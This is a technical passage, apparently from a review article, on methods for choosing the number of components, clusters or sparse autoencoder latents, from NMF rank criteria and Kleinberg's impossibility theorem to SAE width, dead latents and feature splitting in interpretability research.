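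Nebgen and colleagues compared a different group of methods on 2,679 synthetic matrices with up to 16 components. Cophenetic correlation found the exact number of components for 19% of the matrices, and AIC did for 52%. Their AIC formula adds a penalty of only 2 per component, although each component adds n + d parameters. This light penalty may have lowered AIC's score. Automatic relevance determination, which starts with too many components and uses a Bayesian prior to shrink the unnecessary ones to zero, was right for 71%.

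Nebgen and colleagues' own method found the right number for more than 99% of the test matrices. It runs NMF on many slightly altered copies of the data and calculates AIC and the silhouettes of the resulting concepts at each m. A small neural network then predicts the right number from these values. But the network had been trained on 58,660 matrices generated the same way as the test matrices. According to *On Rank Selection in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Using Concordance*, it did poorly on other types.

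That paper tested cophenetic correlation on a more varied set of 2,500 synthetic matrices, with between 3 and 27 components. The median estimate was 6 components too low. Concordance, an alternative score that measures whether random starts lead to the same concepts as a fixed start, was 3 too low. Dividing each score by the reconstruction error changed the median error to 1 too high for cophenetic correlation and 0 for concordance. Stability alone therefore favoured small dictionaries, at least in these tests.

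For handwritten digits, the same paper takes the correct number to be 10, one for each digit, and concordance divided by error gives that number. Nebgen and colleagues tentatively found 15 with their method, and they cite another study that settled on 46. People write some digits in more than one way, so there is no strong reason to expect one concept per digit. Comparing the result with human categories tests whether a method finds the number that is easiest for people to interpret, more than whether it finds the number that best fits the data.

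### Letting the number grow with the data

Another approach is to put a probability distribution over m. A Dirichlet process mixture is a clustering model that does this by adding activations one at a time. Activation number i starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), where α is a setting, and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size. Before the model is fitted to data, the expected number of clusters for n activations grows roughly as α ln n. With α = 1, it is about 7 for a thousand activations and 14 for a million.

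The Indian buffet process is the equivalent for concepts that can combine. Its name comes from customers who each take several dishes from a buffet. Activation number i uses each existing concept with probability c/i, where c is the number of earlier activations that used it. It then adds a random number of new concepts, α/i on average. The expected total after n activations is:

α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ α × (ln n + 0.58)

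Each activation uses α concepts on average, so α corresponds to s. With 50 active concepts per activation, the formula gives about 720 concepts for a million activations and about 1,070 for a billion. Many sparse autoencoders are much wider than that. These figures are expectations before seeing the data, and the data can raise the number. In versions with extra parameters, the number of concepts can also grow faster, as a power of n.

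For clustering, letting the number of clusters grow is a poor way to find the true number. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) applies a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single normal distribution. The model's clusters are also normal and have exactly the right width. As the amount of data grows, the probability the model assigns to there being exactly one cluster, the correct number, goes to 0.

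This happens because there are so many ways to split off a few points. With α = 1, the prior probability of a single cluster is 1/n. There are n ways to put one point in a cluster of its own, and their combined prior probability is almost the same, 1/(n − 1). The data can't rule these out, because a cluster with one member fits that member well. These splits alone keep the probability of one cluster from settling above about 74%. Splitting off groups of two, three or more points adds more probability to the wrong answer. Groups of size k contribute roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

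The model can still describe the overall distribution of the data accurately, since the surplus clusters are tiny. Some researchers ignore them. Miller and Harrison object that anyone who does this has abandoned the model and no longer knows what assumptions justify the answer. Their more general paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the result to a wide class of models and cluster shapes. It is less clear how much this matters for a dataset of ordinary size. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that the speed of convergence is unknown and that the choice of α may matter more.

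Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior on the number of clusters. Under general conditions, the estimated number then converges to the true one. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes other fixes, including merging surplus clusters afterwards and putting a prior on α. The convergence guarantee for a prior on the number of clusters assumes that real clusters have the shape specified in the model. If a cluster is skewed and the model allows only Gaussian clusters, the model will need several Gaussians to describe it, and more as additional data show its shape in finer detail.

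Ohn (2022), in *The convergent Indian buffet process*, made a similar change to the buffet, so that the total number of concepts follows a Poisson distribution whose mean approaches a fixed value γ as the number of objects grows. Ohn tested this on simulated data with four true factors and between 50 and 300 measured variables, which served as the objects. The standard process overestimated the number of factors, and the error grew as variables were added, while the convergent process stayed close to four. Ohn had set γ to 1, well below the true four, so the data outweighed the prior. But the method assumes that the number of factors has a ceiling, and whether this is true of a network layer is part of what researchers want to find out.

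### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

All of these methods define a good clustering in their own way. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked whether a few simple requirements could settle the matter for every method at once. A clustering function, in his sense, takes the distances between n points and divides the points into groups. He proposed three properties:

- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
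- **Richness:** every possible division of the points is the output for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them leaves the clusters unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering function has scale-invariance, consistency and richness together. Scale-invariance means that multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged. Consistency means that the clusters also stay the same when distances within them shrink and distances between them grow. Richness means that every possible division of the data results from some set of distances. Suppose a function with the first two properties divides a set of photographs into dogs and cats for some distances, and into beagles, terriers and cats for others. We can then construct a third set of distances, with photographs of the same breed of dog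 very close together, beagles somewhat further from terriers, and cats close to each other but far from all the dogs. With suitable values, scale-invariance and consistency require the function to return both divisions for these distances, which is impossible. A function with those two properties therefore can't produce both divisions, so it lacks richness.

1. Start with distances that give dogs and cats.
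2. Pull the beagles very close together, and do the same with the terriers and the cats, but keep the two breeds as far apart as before. Distances have only shrunk within clusters, so by consistency the output is still dogs and cats.
3. Multiply all distances by a large number, so that the breeds are far apart but each breed is still tight. By scale-invariance the output is still dogs and cats.
4. The photographs now form three tight, distant groups. Starting from the distances that gave beagles, terriers and cats, one can get here by shrinking distances within those clusters and increasing distances between them. By consistency the output must be beagles, terriers and cats, which contradicts step 3.

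A function with scale-invariance and consistency can therefore never produce both a division and a finer version of it. Richness requires it to produce every possible division, so no function can have all three properties.

Fixing the number of clusters, m, avoids the contradiction, because splitting a cluster would change the number. But it gives up richness, since divisions into any other number of clusters are no longer possible. Kleinberg showed that single linkage, which keeps merging the two clusters whose nearest members are closest until m clusters remain, has the other two properties, scale-invariance and consistency. If it instead stops merging at a fixed distance, it loses scale-invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it loses consistency. A rule that chooses m from the data must also give up at least one of the three properties. Kleinberg also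 proved that k-means violates consistency even when m is fixed.

The theorem only rules out a method with these exact properties, and many researchers have argued that the properties are too strict. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) argues that richness is the problem. It notes that excluding only the division in which every point is its own cluster removes the contradiction, if consistency also allows clusters to split. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) argues that the problem is consistency, because shrinking distances can create new clusters inside an old one. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) lists several proposed replacements for consistency. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) shows that a version of the theorem also holds for networks of connected points, and proposes a different form of consistency to avoid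 it.

In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) used a tree of nested clusters as the output instead of a single set. The tree can contain a cluster of dogs and, within it, clusters of beagles and terriers, so step 4 no longer causes a contradiction. They proved that infinitely many tree-building methods satisfy versions of all three properties. The methods can disagree about much of the tree, but any finite collection of them agrees on clusters that are sufficiently well separated. This helps anyone who wants to know which clusters are real, but it doesn't give a value of m. Someone who needs a single set of clusters still has to decide where to cut the tree, as with the leukaemia patients.

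Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that it makes little sense to look for the best clustering without knowing what it is for. Hennig similarly concludes in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that researchers should say which qualities they need, such as compact groups or wide gaps between them, and choose the method and the number of clusters accordingly. That settles how to choose the readable number, but not how to choose M.

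### Which assumptions fail on activations?

The criteria are most plausible for a single class. The matrix criteria require far fewer concepts than the layer has dimensions. CRAFT's 25 concepts met this requirement, so a singular value threshold could have provided a check on that number. This would have taken little computation, far less than cross-validation.

For a whole layer, m may well be larger than d, and then most of the matrix criteria can't give the right answer. The rank of A is never more than d. For example, when Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two numbers, the rank of its activations could not have been more than two. The non-negative rank of A is also at most d, because a dictionary with one concept per neuron rebuilds every non-negative activation exactly. The elbow must therefore come at or before m = d. Cross-validation on hidden entries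 fails for a similar reason, because a dictionary with one concept per neuron can fit the visible entries perfectly without constraining its predictions for the hidden ones. The singular value threshold always returns fewer than d/2 concepts, because its cutoff is above the median singular value.

A criterion for dictionaries larger than d must account for both m and s, as description length does for sparse autoencoders. Clustering criteria such as the silhouette can select more than d clusters, but they count groups rather than features that combine.

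Noise is also different in a network. The synthetic tests added random numbers to a clean matrix, but a trained network normally produces the same activation every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement error to remove. What the dictionary doesn't reconstruct comes from the network's own computation and may include weak or rare features. A feature that is active on one input in 100,000 adds very little to the total variation, so a method that separates signal from noise by size would probably discard it, even if the network uses it whenever it appears.

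Penalties such as BIC have the opposite problem when there is a lot of data. Suppose each new concept adds 4,000 parameters, one for each dimension of the layer, and the researcher has a billion activations. BIC accepts the concept if it raises the total log-likelihood by more than 2,000 × ln(1,000,000,000), or about 41,000, which is only 0.00004 per activation. No simple model describes activations perfectly, so BIC could keep accepting new concepts long after they stop corresponding to anything the network uses. The formula also treats the activations as independent, which they are not when thousands of them come from the same document.

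## Why do sparse autoencoders use thousands to millions of latents?

The usual argument for a very wide dictionary is that a language model encodes many concepts and may store them in superposition. Theoretical estimates of how many features a layer of realistic size could store vary by many orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions. Researchers have therefore chosen the width of sparse autoencoders mainly based on computing budgets, measured curves of reconstruction error, and trial and error.

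### How many features could a layer store?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's value on the input. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a weighted sum of the neurons, called a linear probe, recovers its value to within a small error. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for M features if at most s are active at once.

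If features don't have to be linearly accessible, the number of dimensions d only has to be of the order of s × log(M/s), where s is the number of active features and M is the total number of features. This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The decoder picks the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation. For 50 active features out of a million, s × log(M/s) is about 500. This figure omits a constant factor, but a layer with a few thousand dimensions might well have more than enough.

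The next layer of a network can't carry out such a search in one step. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that d of the order of s² × log M is enough, and that a layer needs nearly that much, at least of the order of (s²/log s) × log(M/s). The number of features, M, appears only inside a logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. But d has to grow much faster with the number of features active at once, s, roughly as its square.

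Random directions are enough to prove the first of these two results:

1. Give each feature a direction whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random. Every direction then has length one.
2. Read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. This returns the feature's own value plus some interference. Each other active feature contributes its own value times the overlap (the dot product) between the two directions.
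3. Suppose that no overlap is larger than t and that all values lie between −1 and 1. The total interference is then less than s × t.
4. Set t = 0.5/s. The interference stays below 0.5, so a cutoff of one half separates features with value 1 from features with value 0.

Two random directions overlap by more than t with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−d·t²/2). M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so a set of M directions with every overlap below t exists as long as M is below about exp(d·t²/4). The following figures come from applying that formula to a layer with d = 4,096.

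| Active features (s) | Largest allowed overlap (t) | Directions the construction guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 0.125 | 9 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 |

When s is 6 or more, the construction guarantees fewer directions than the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee is then not useful, because 4,096 orthogonal directions would have no interference. Storing a million features this way with s = 50 would take about 550,000 dimensions, far more than the few thousand in a typical language model layer.

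The lower bound shows that a cleverer arrangement can't do much better. If d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds noticeably to the other. There are then so many such pairs that at least one probe responds to 2s other features. At least s of those shift its reading in the same direction, and when these s features are active together, the error exceeds the limit.

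However, both results cover the worst case, in which every combination of s features must be readable. With random directions, the contributions of different features usually largely cancel. For s = 50 and d = 4,096, with all active features at value 1, the interference is typically about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. By a rough calculation, it would exceed 0.5 for about three absent features in a million. A network that tolerates a few false readings per input could therefore store a million features in this layer, even though the worst-case guarantee fails at s = 6.

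The same distinction explains two results that seem to conflict. A ReLU readout did far better than a linear one in the example of two features stored in one number, but Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change how fast the required d grows. The ReLU in the two-feature example is nearly perfect only on average, because the two features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues observe that bounds which appear to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors, so they fix all three before measuring superposition as the number of readable features per dimension.

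Storing a feature is also easier than using it. A next layer with 10,000 neurons applies only 10,000 linear probes, so it can't read a million features one by one. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers. A network may therefore use far fewer features than its layers could store.

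Garg and colleagues show that comparing directions can be an unreliable way to count features. Each feature has one direction that represents it in the activation and another that reads it, which correspond roughly to a latent's decoder and encoder weights. They construct a case in which the representing directions of all the features are nearly parallel, yet linear probes still recover every feature's value. This is impossible if both kinds of vector must have a length close to one. If lengths can vary, two latents with similar decoder directions may represent different features.

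*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions another estimate, based on theory and memorization experiments, in which the number of things a model can store grows with the square of d. For d = 4,096, that would be about 17 million if the constant were one. Depending on the assumptions, the same layer could hold tens of thousands, millions or trillions of features. These results limit M without estimating it, but they make a dictionary with millions of latents reasonable to try.

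### The widths that researchers have chosen

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer language model, then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of its 512 neurons. Each SAE learned from 8 billion activations. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents, an expansion factor of 8 that they call modest. They looked for a simple measure of dictionary quality, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, but found nothing satisfactory, so they had no such score for comparing widths.

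Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic dictionary learning methods, which search for the best combination of concepts for each activation. They chose an SAE instead partly because they worried that these methods might be too strong and recover features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as a layer of the network, so it should be about as good at reading features as the network is. SAEs are also easy to train on very large datasets, and the team found that more data made the concepts sharper and easier to interpret.

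In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released by Anthropic in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The activations came from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. The researchers used scaling laws to guide the training settings.

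At about the same time, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE of similar size, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They imposed a hard cap on s instead of a penalty. They argued that language models learn many concepts, so an autoencoder has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones. This supports using a large dictionary, but it doesn't favour 16 million latents over 5 million or 500 million.

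Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, released so that other researchers need not train their own. Every layer of the two smaller models has SAEs with the standard width of 16,384, and selected layers also have wider ones, up to about a million. Several SAEs of the same width were trained with different sparsity penalties, so users can also choose s. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, also offers widths from 16,384 to about a million.

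| Network | Source | d | Width (m) | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Bricken and colleagues | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 1 to 256 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | undisclosed | 1, 4 and 34 million | unknown |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | undisclosed | up to 16 million | unknown |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma Scope | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 7 to 455 |

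Nearly all of these widths are powers of two, such as 16,384 (2¹⁴) and 34 million (2²⁵, rounded). Powers of two are convenient for computer hardware, but nobody would expect the number of features in a network to be one.

The expansion factors for Claude 3 Sonnet depend on a guess about its size. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calculates factors of 83, 333 and 2,833 by assuming that d is about 12,000, as in GPT-3. Its author suspects that d is closer to 8,200, which would make the largest factor about 4,100. The author's own team had mostly used a factor of 2. Within a short period, widths for language models grew from about twice the layer's dimensions to perhaps thousands of times, without any new evidence about M.

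The main constraint at this scale is compute. An SAE has about 2 × m × d weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. The largest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 134 million weights. With d = 8,200, the 34-million-latent SAE would have more than 550 billion. Covering the whole network at that width would require training a separate SAE for every layer.

### Scaling laws for reconstruction error

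A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the error of a larger one. For SAEs it has two main inputs, m and s. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to their GPT-4 autoencoders:

error(m, s) = exp(α + β₁ ln s + β₂ ln m + γ ln s ln m) + exp(ζ + η ln s)

The Greek letters are constants estimated from the runs. For a fixed s, the first term is a power law in m with exponent β₂ + γ ln s, so multiplying m by a given factor always reduces the term by the same percentage. Gao and colleagues found a negative γ, so widening the dictionary helps more when more latents may be active at once. The second term doesn't depend on m, so it is a floor that widening the dictionary can't lower, although allowing more active latents can.

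If the exponent is −0.16, each doubling of m removes about 10% of the error above the floor, whether it goes from 1,000 to 2,000 latents or from 8 million to 16 million, so there is no width at which more latents stop helping. The curve may still seem to have an elbow on an ordinary plot, but the elbow's position depends on the range plotted. The curve seems to flatten somewhere above 1,000 latents if the plot stops at 10,000, and somewhere above a million if it continues to 10 million. The elbow rule would therefore mainly reflect the size of the largest dictionary the researcher trained.

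The floor doesn't provide a stopping point either, because the error gets closer to it with every doubling but never reaches it. The researcher still has to choose how close is close enough. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula only for small s, because reconstruction becomes trivial as s approaches d.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, varied both inputs in a smaller system. They trained SAEs on a 512-dimensional layer of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather forecasting model, using widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, each with s at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. At every width, the error fell roughly as a power law in s, but at the smallest values of s, the width made no measurable difference. This agrees with the idea that extra latents help less when few may be active, though MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that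 it could also be because many latents in the sparsest SAEs were never used.

Scaling laws can still show how to divide a fixed computing budget between a wider dictionary and longer training. A dictionary that is too wide for the budget doesn't train for long enough, and one that is too narrow stops improving. Templeton and colleagues found the number of latents and training steps that gave the lowest training loss at each of several budgets. Both numbers grew as power laws of the budget, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The choice of m under this method therefore depends on the budget, and ten times the budget would give a larger m for the same layer of the same network.

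A wider SAE can reduce its loss by learning a concept that a smaller one missed, or by splitting a concept the smaller one had already learned into more specific ones. The loss curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How common does a concept have to be?

A latent reduces error only on inputs where it is active, so a latent for a common concept reduces the total error much more than one for a rare concept. If an SAE has too few latents for every concept, training tends to use them on concepts that are common or that account for a large part of the activation when they occur.

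Templeton and colleagues checked whether three SAEs had latents dedicated to concepts whose frequency they could estimate, such as individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The 34-million-latent SAE had only about 12 million latents in use, so its threshold was about one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

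Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE, which had 34 million latents. The model must represent the other boroughs somehow, so the SAE didn't capture everything the model knew about them. However, the model could represent some boroughs as combinations of other features, in which case an SAE with a latent for each borough would have more latents than the model has features for them.

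Extending the relationship gives a rough idea of how wide an SAE might need to be for full coverage. To represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need about a billion latents in use. With d = 8,200, it would have about 16 trillion weights. This extrapolates almost a hundred times beyond the range that Templeton and colleagues tested, and the relationship may not hold that far.

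The width an SAE needs before it has a latent for a given concept depends partly on how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text. An SAE trained only on chemistry papers would presumably have latents for rare elements at a much smaller width than one trained on general text, and might have none for London. To estimate M from this relationship, a researcher would need to know how often each of the network's features occurs, including those that no SAE has found.

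Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a wide dictionary for a similar reason. They studied networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Because most of the activations come from image patches, and far fewer come from words or from the actions the robot is about to take, they set m to 4d so that some latents would be left for the words and actions. This gives 16,384 latents for a layer with d = 4,096.

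### Dead latents

Many latents in a wide SAE never or almost never activate. Training a standard SAE on an input adjusts only the latents that are active on it, because slightly changing an inactive latent's weights would not change the output. A latent that has stopped activating therefore gets no updates that could make it active again.

A large proportion of an SAE's latents can be dead, meaning that they never activate on the sample of text used for the count. Templeton and colleagues reported about 2% dead latents in their 1-million-latent SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest SAE was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many latents in use. It is therefore more accurate to say that it found about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet than 34 million.

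The number of dead latents depends heavily on the training method, so dead latents don't necessarily mean that the network has run out of features to find. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had not activated for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly, which allowed an SAE of the same width to represent more features. Gao and colleagues used another method, and only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. In the 4-million-latent SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% were dead. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ as well as the training, but the higher figure probably reflects the training at least in part.

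MacMillan and Ouellette used Gao and colleagues' method on GraphCast, and it works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not been among the s strongest for the last 5 million activations.
2. Rebuild each activation in the usual way and calculate what is missing.
3. Let the 512 dead latents that respond most strongly try to rebuild the missing part.
4. Add their error to the training loss with a weight of 1/32, so that dead latents receive corrections and have a chance to become useful.

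This took longer when s was smaller, especially in wide dictionaries. Some of the sparsest SAEs never reached 90% of latents in use, even with 2.39 billion activations to learn from. So the number of latents in use can depend on m, s and the length of training, even for the same network.

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs that differ only in width. The researchers looked for the different ways in which an image-generating diffusion model can draw the same thing, such as a monster. They generated many pictures from one prompt and calculated, for pairs of pictures, how the internal vector for the word "monster" would have to change to turn one into the other. They trained the SAEs on these changes, called gradients, instead of on activations. They used six widths, with s = 32 and the same 50,000 gradients of 2,048 dimensions, and counted every latent that was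 active at least once. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Width (m) | Latents used | Share of m | Increase over previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | 49% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 41% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | 42% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | 45% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 41% |

Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the additional width is wasted, and they use 2,048 latents as the most efficient choice. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid unused latents. But the number of used latents grows by more than 40% with every doubling of the width m, roughly as the square root of m. If the gradients contained a fixed number of directions that a large enough SAE would find, the increases should eventually shrink towards zero. Across this range, the number of used latents is no better than the width as an estimate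 of how many directions there are.

The same study includes a small system in which the right number was known in principle. Skierś and colleagues trained a diffusion model to draw squares, triangles and circles, and controlled how many properties of each shape could vary. Circles varied in six (three for colour, one for size and two for position). A separate method for estimating dimensions gave the correct number for squares (three) and triangles (four), but eight for circles. Moving along the two extra directions changed the picture six to nine times as much as moving along random directions did, so they were not simply errors. The model had learned to respond to directions that corresponded to nothing in its training data, so even a complete list of the properties in the data would have given the wrong number for the network.

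A dictionary wider than the layer doesn't have to contain unused latents. In Ahmed, Nag and colleagues' tests with a physical robot, the SAE for the part of the network that processes images and language had 8,192 latents, again four times d, and all of them were used. On average, only 39 were active at once in one task and 30 in the other, and they left about 2% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the image generator's SAE, 27% of latents were unused at an expansion factor of only 1. An expansion factor that leaves many latents unused for one network and dataset may therefore leave none unused for another.

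### Choosing a width by trial

Researchers who apply SAEs outside language models often test a few expansion factors and keep the one that looks best. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, did this for networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, with an average of 32 active latents. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that were harder to interpret. The largest had many more dead latents and tended to fragment concepts. They used 16 in all their experiments because they judged it the best balance between reconstruction, latents in use and interpretability.

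Such a test can rule out a poor choice, but its result depends on which factors the researcher compares. With only three options, the middle one is likely to look like a compromise between two extremes. If the options had been 2, 4 and 8, or 32, 64 and 128, the same reasoning might have led to 4 or 64. The choice also depends on how much weight the researcher gives each criterion. Skierś and colleagues counted latents in use and chose the smallest of their six widths, while reconstruction error alone would normally favour the largest.

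The value of s often comes from a similar rule of thumb. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues generally adjusted the sparsity penalty to get as close as possible to 50 active latents. This target worked for some of their networks, but not for π0.5 in simulation. At four of the six places they examined in that network, the SAE closest to 50 active latents reconstructed the activations worse than always predicting the average activation. They set the penalty separately at those four places and accepted more active latents, 66 in one part of the network and 125 in another.

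People who have labelled examples of the concepts they care about can choose a dictionary size by checking which dictionary contains the best latent for each concept. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for three kinds of extreme weather. They scored each latent on how well it predicted where experts and volunteers had marked an event. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of events found with the share of detections that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

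The results differed by weather type. For atmospheric blocking, where a stationary pressure system diverts the usual flow of air, no latent at any width scored above 0.1. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, scores showed no clear trend with width. One of the network's own neurons already scored 0.30, and only one SAE's best latent did worse. For tropical cyclones, the best neuron scored 0.01, and a latent from an SAE with 4,096 latents scored 0.48. Widths of 2,048 and 4,096 gave the best results, and the two larger dictionaries did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that the larger ones split cyclones among several latents, perhaps one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons, so that no single latent covered them all.

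## What happens to a concept when the dictionary grows?

When researchers train a wider sparse autoencoder on the same layer, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent from the smaller dictionary. They call this feature splitting. Splitting makes concepts hard to count because the number of latents can rise without the dictionary capturing anything new.

### The first examples

Bricken and colleagues found splitting when they compared SAEs of different widths on their one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent was active on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One was more active on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the team decoded the strings that activated it most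 strongly and found ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

The letter and digit latents predict slightly different next tokens. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The digit latent therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token.

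Another broad latent was active on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest of the three dictionaries, it had split into separate latents for different subjects. One for abstract algebra and topology promoted "quotient" and "subgroup", one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory promoted "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

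In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. In the same part of the dictionary, the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents, while none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

### More clusters are always smaller clusters

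Concepts become narrower as the dictionary grows partly because of arithmetic. When k-means divides n points into m clusters, the average cluster has n/m points, so doubling m halves the average size whatever the data look like. The smaller clusters are therefore not a discovery about the network.

Something similar holds for SAEs. If s of an SAE's m latents are active on a typical input, the average latent is active on a share s/m of inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs, each twice as wide as the one before, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures for four of the eight.

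| Width (m) | Active latents per token (s) | Reconstruction error | Average share of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 1.4% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.045% |

The dictionary grew by a factor of 128 while s, the average number of latents active per input, barely changed, so the average latent had to fire about 100 times less often. Finding that latents in large SAEs are more specific than those in small ones is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises its concepts.

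A new k-means cluster has to take its members from existing clusters, but a new SAE latent can be active alongside the latents already active on an input and describe part of the activation that the smaller dictionary left out. A larger SAE can therefore add new concepts as well as split existing ones, and the average in the table does not show how much of the growth comes from each.

### How to recognise a split

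Researchers find out which latents have split by comparing the latents of two dictionaries, using either their directions or their activations on a large set of tokens. The usual measure for both is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To compare activations, researchers treat the list of each latent's values on those tokens as a vector.

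Bricken and colleagues compared latents by the similarity of their activity. For each pair, they calculated this similarity on only the tokens where the first latent was active, then on only those where the second was active, and kept the higher result. They linked the pair if the result was above about 0.4, a threshold that kept the diagram readable while still showing much of the splitting. The links did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one width to the next.

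They left out the tokens on which a latent was inactive, and this affects the measured similarity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an idealised split in which each narrow latent copies the broad one on its own portion of the inputs and is zero elsewhere. Over all inputs, the similarity between the broad latent and a narrow one is √p, where p is the narrow latent's share of the broad latent's total squared activation. An even split into two gives 0.71, into three 0.58 and into eleven 0.30, so a perfect split into eleven would look like a weak resemblance. On the tokens where the narrow latent is active, the similarity is 1.

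Leask and colleagues compared directions, which takes much less computation. For the 768-latent and 1,536-latent SAEs, they found that the two measures agreed closely among pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.5 (R² = 0.87). Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this agreement is not guaranteed, even when both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. For example, the narrow latents in their idealised split all share one direction, but no two are ever active together.

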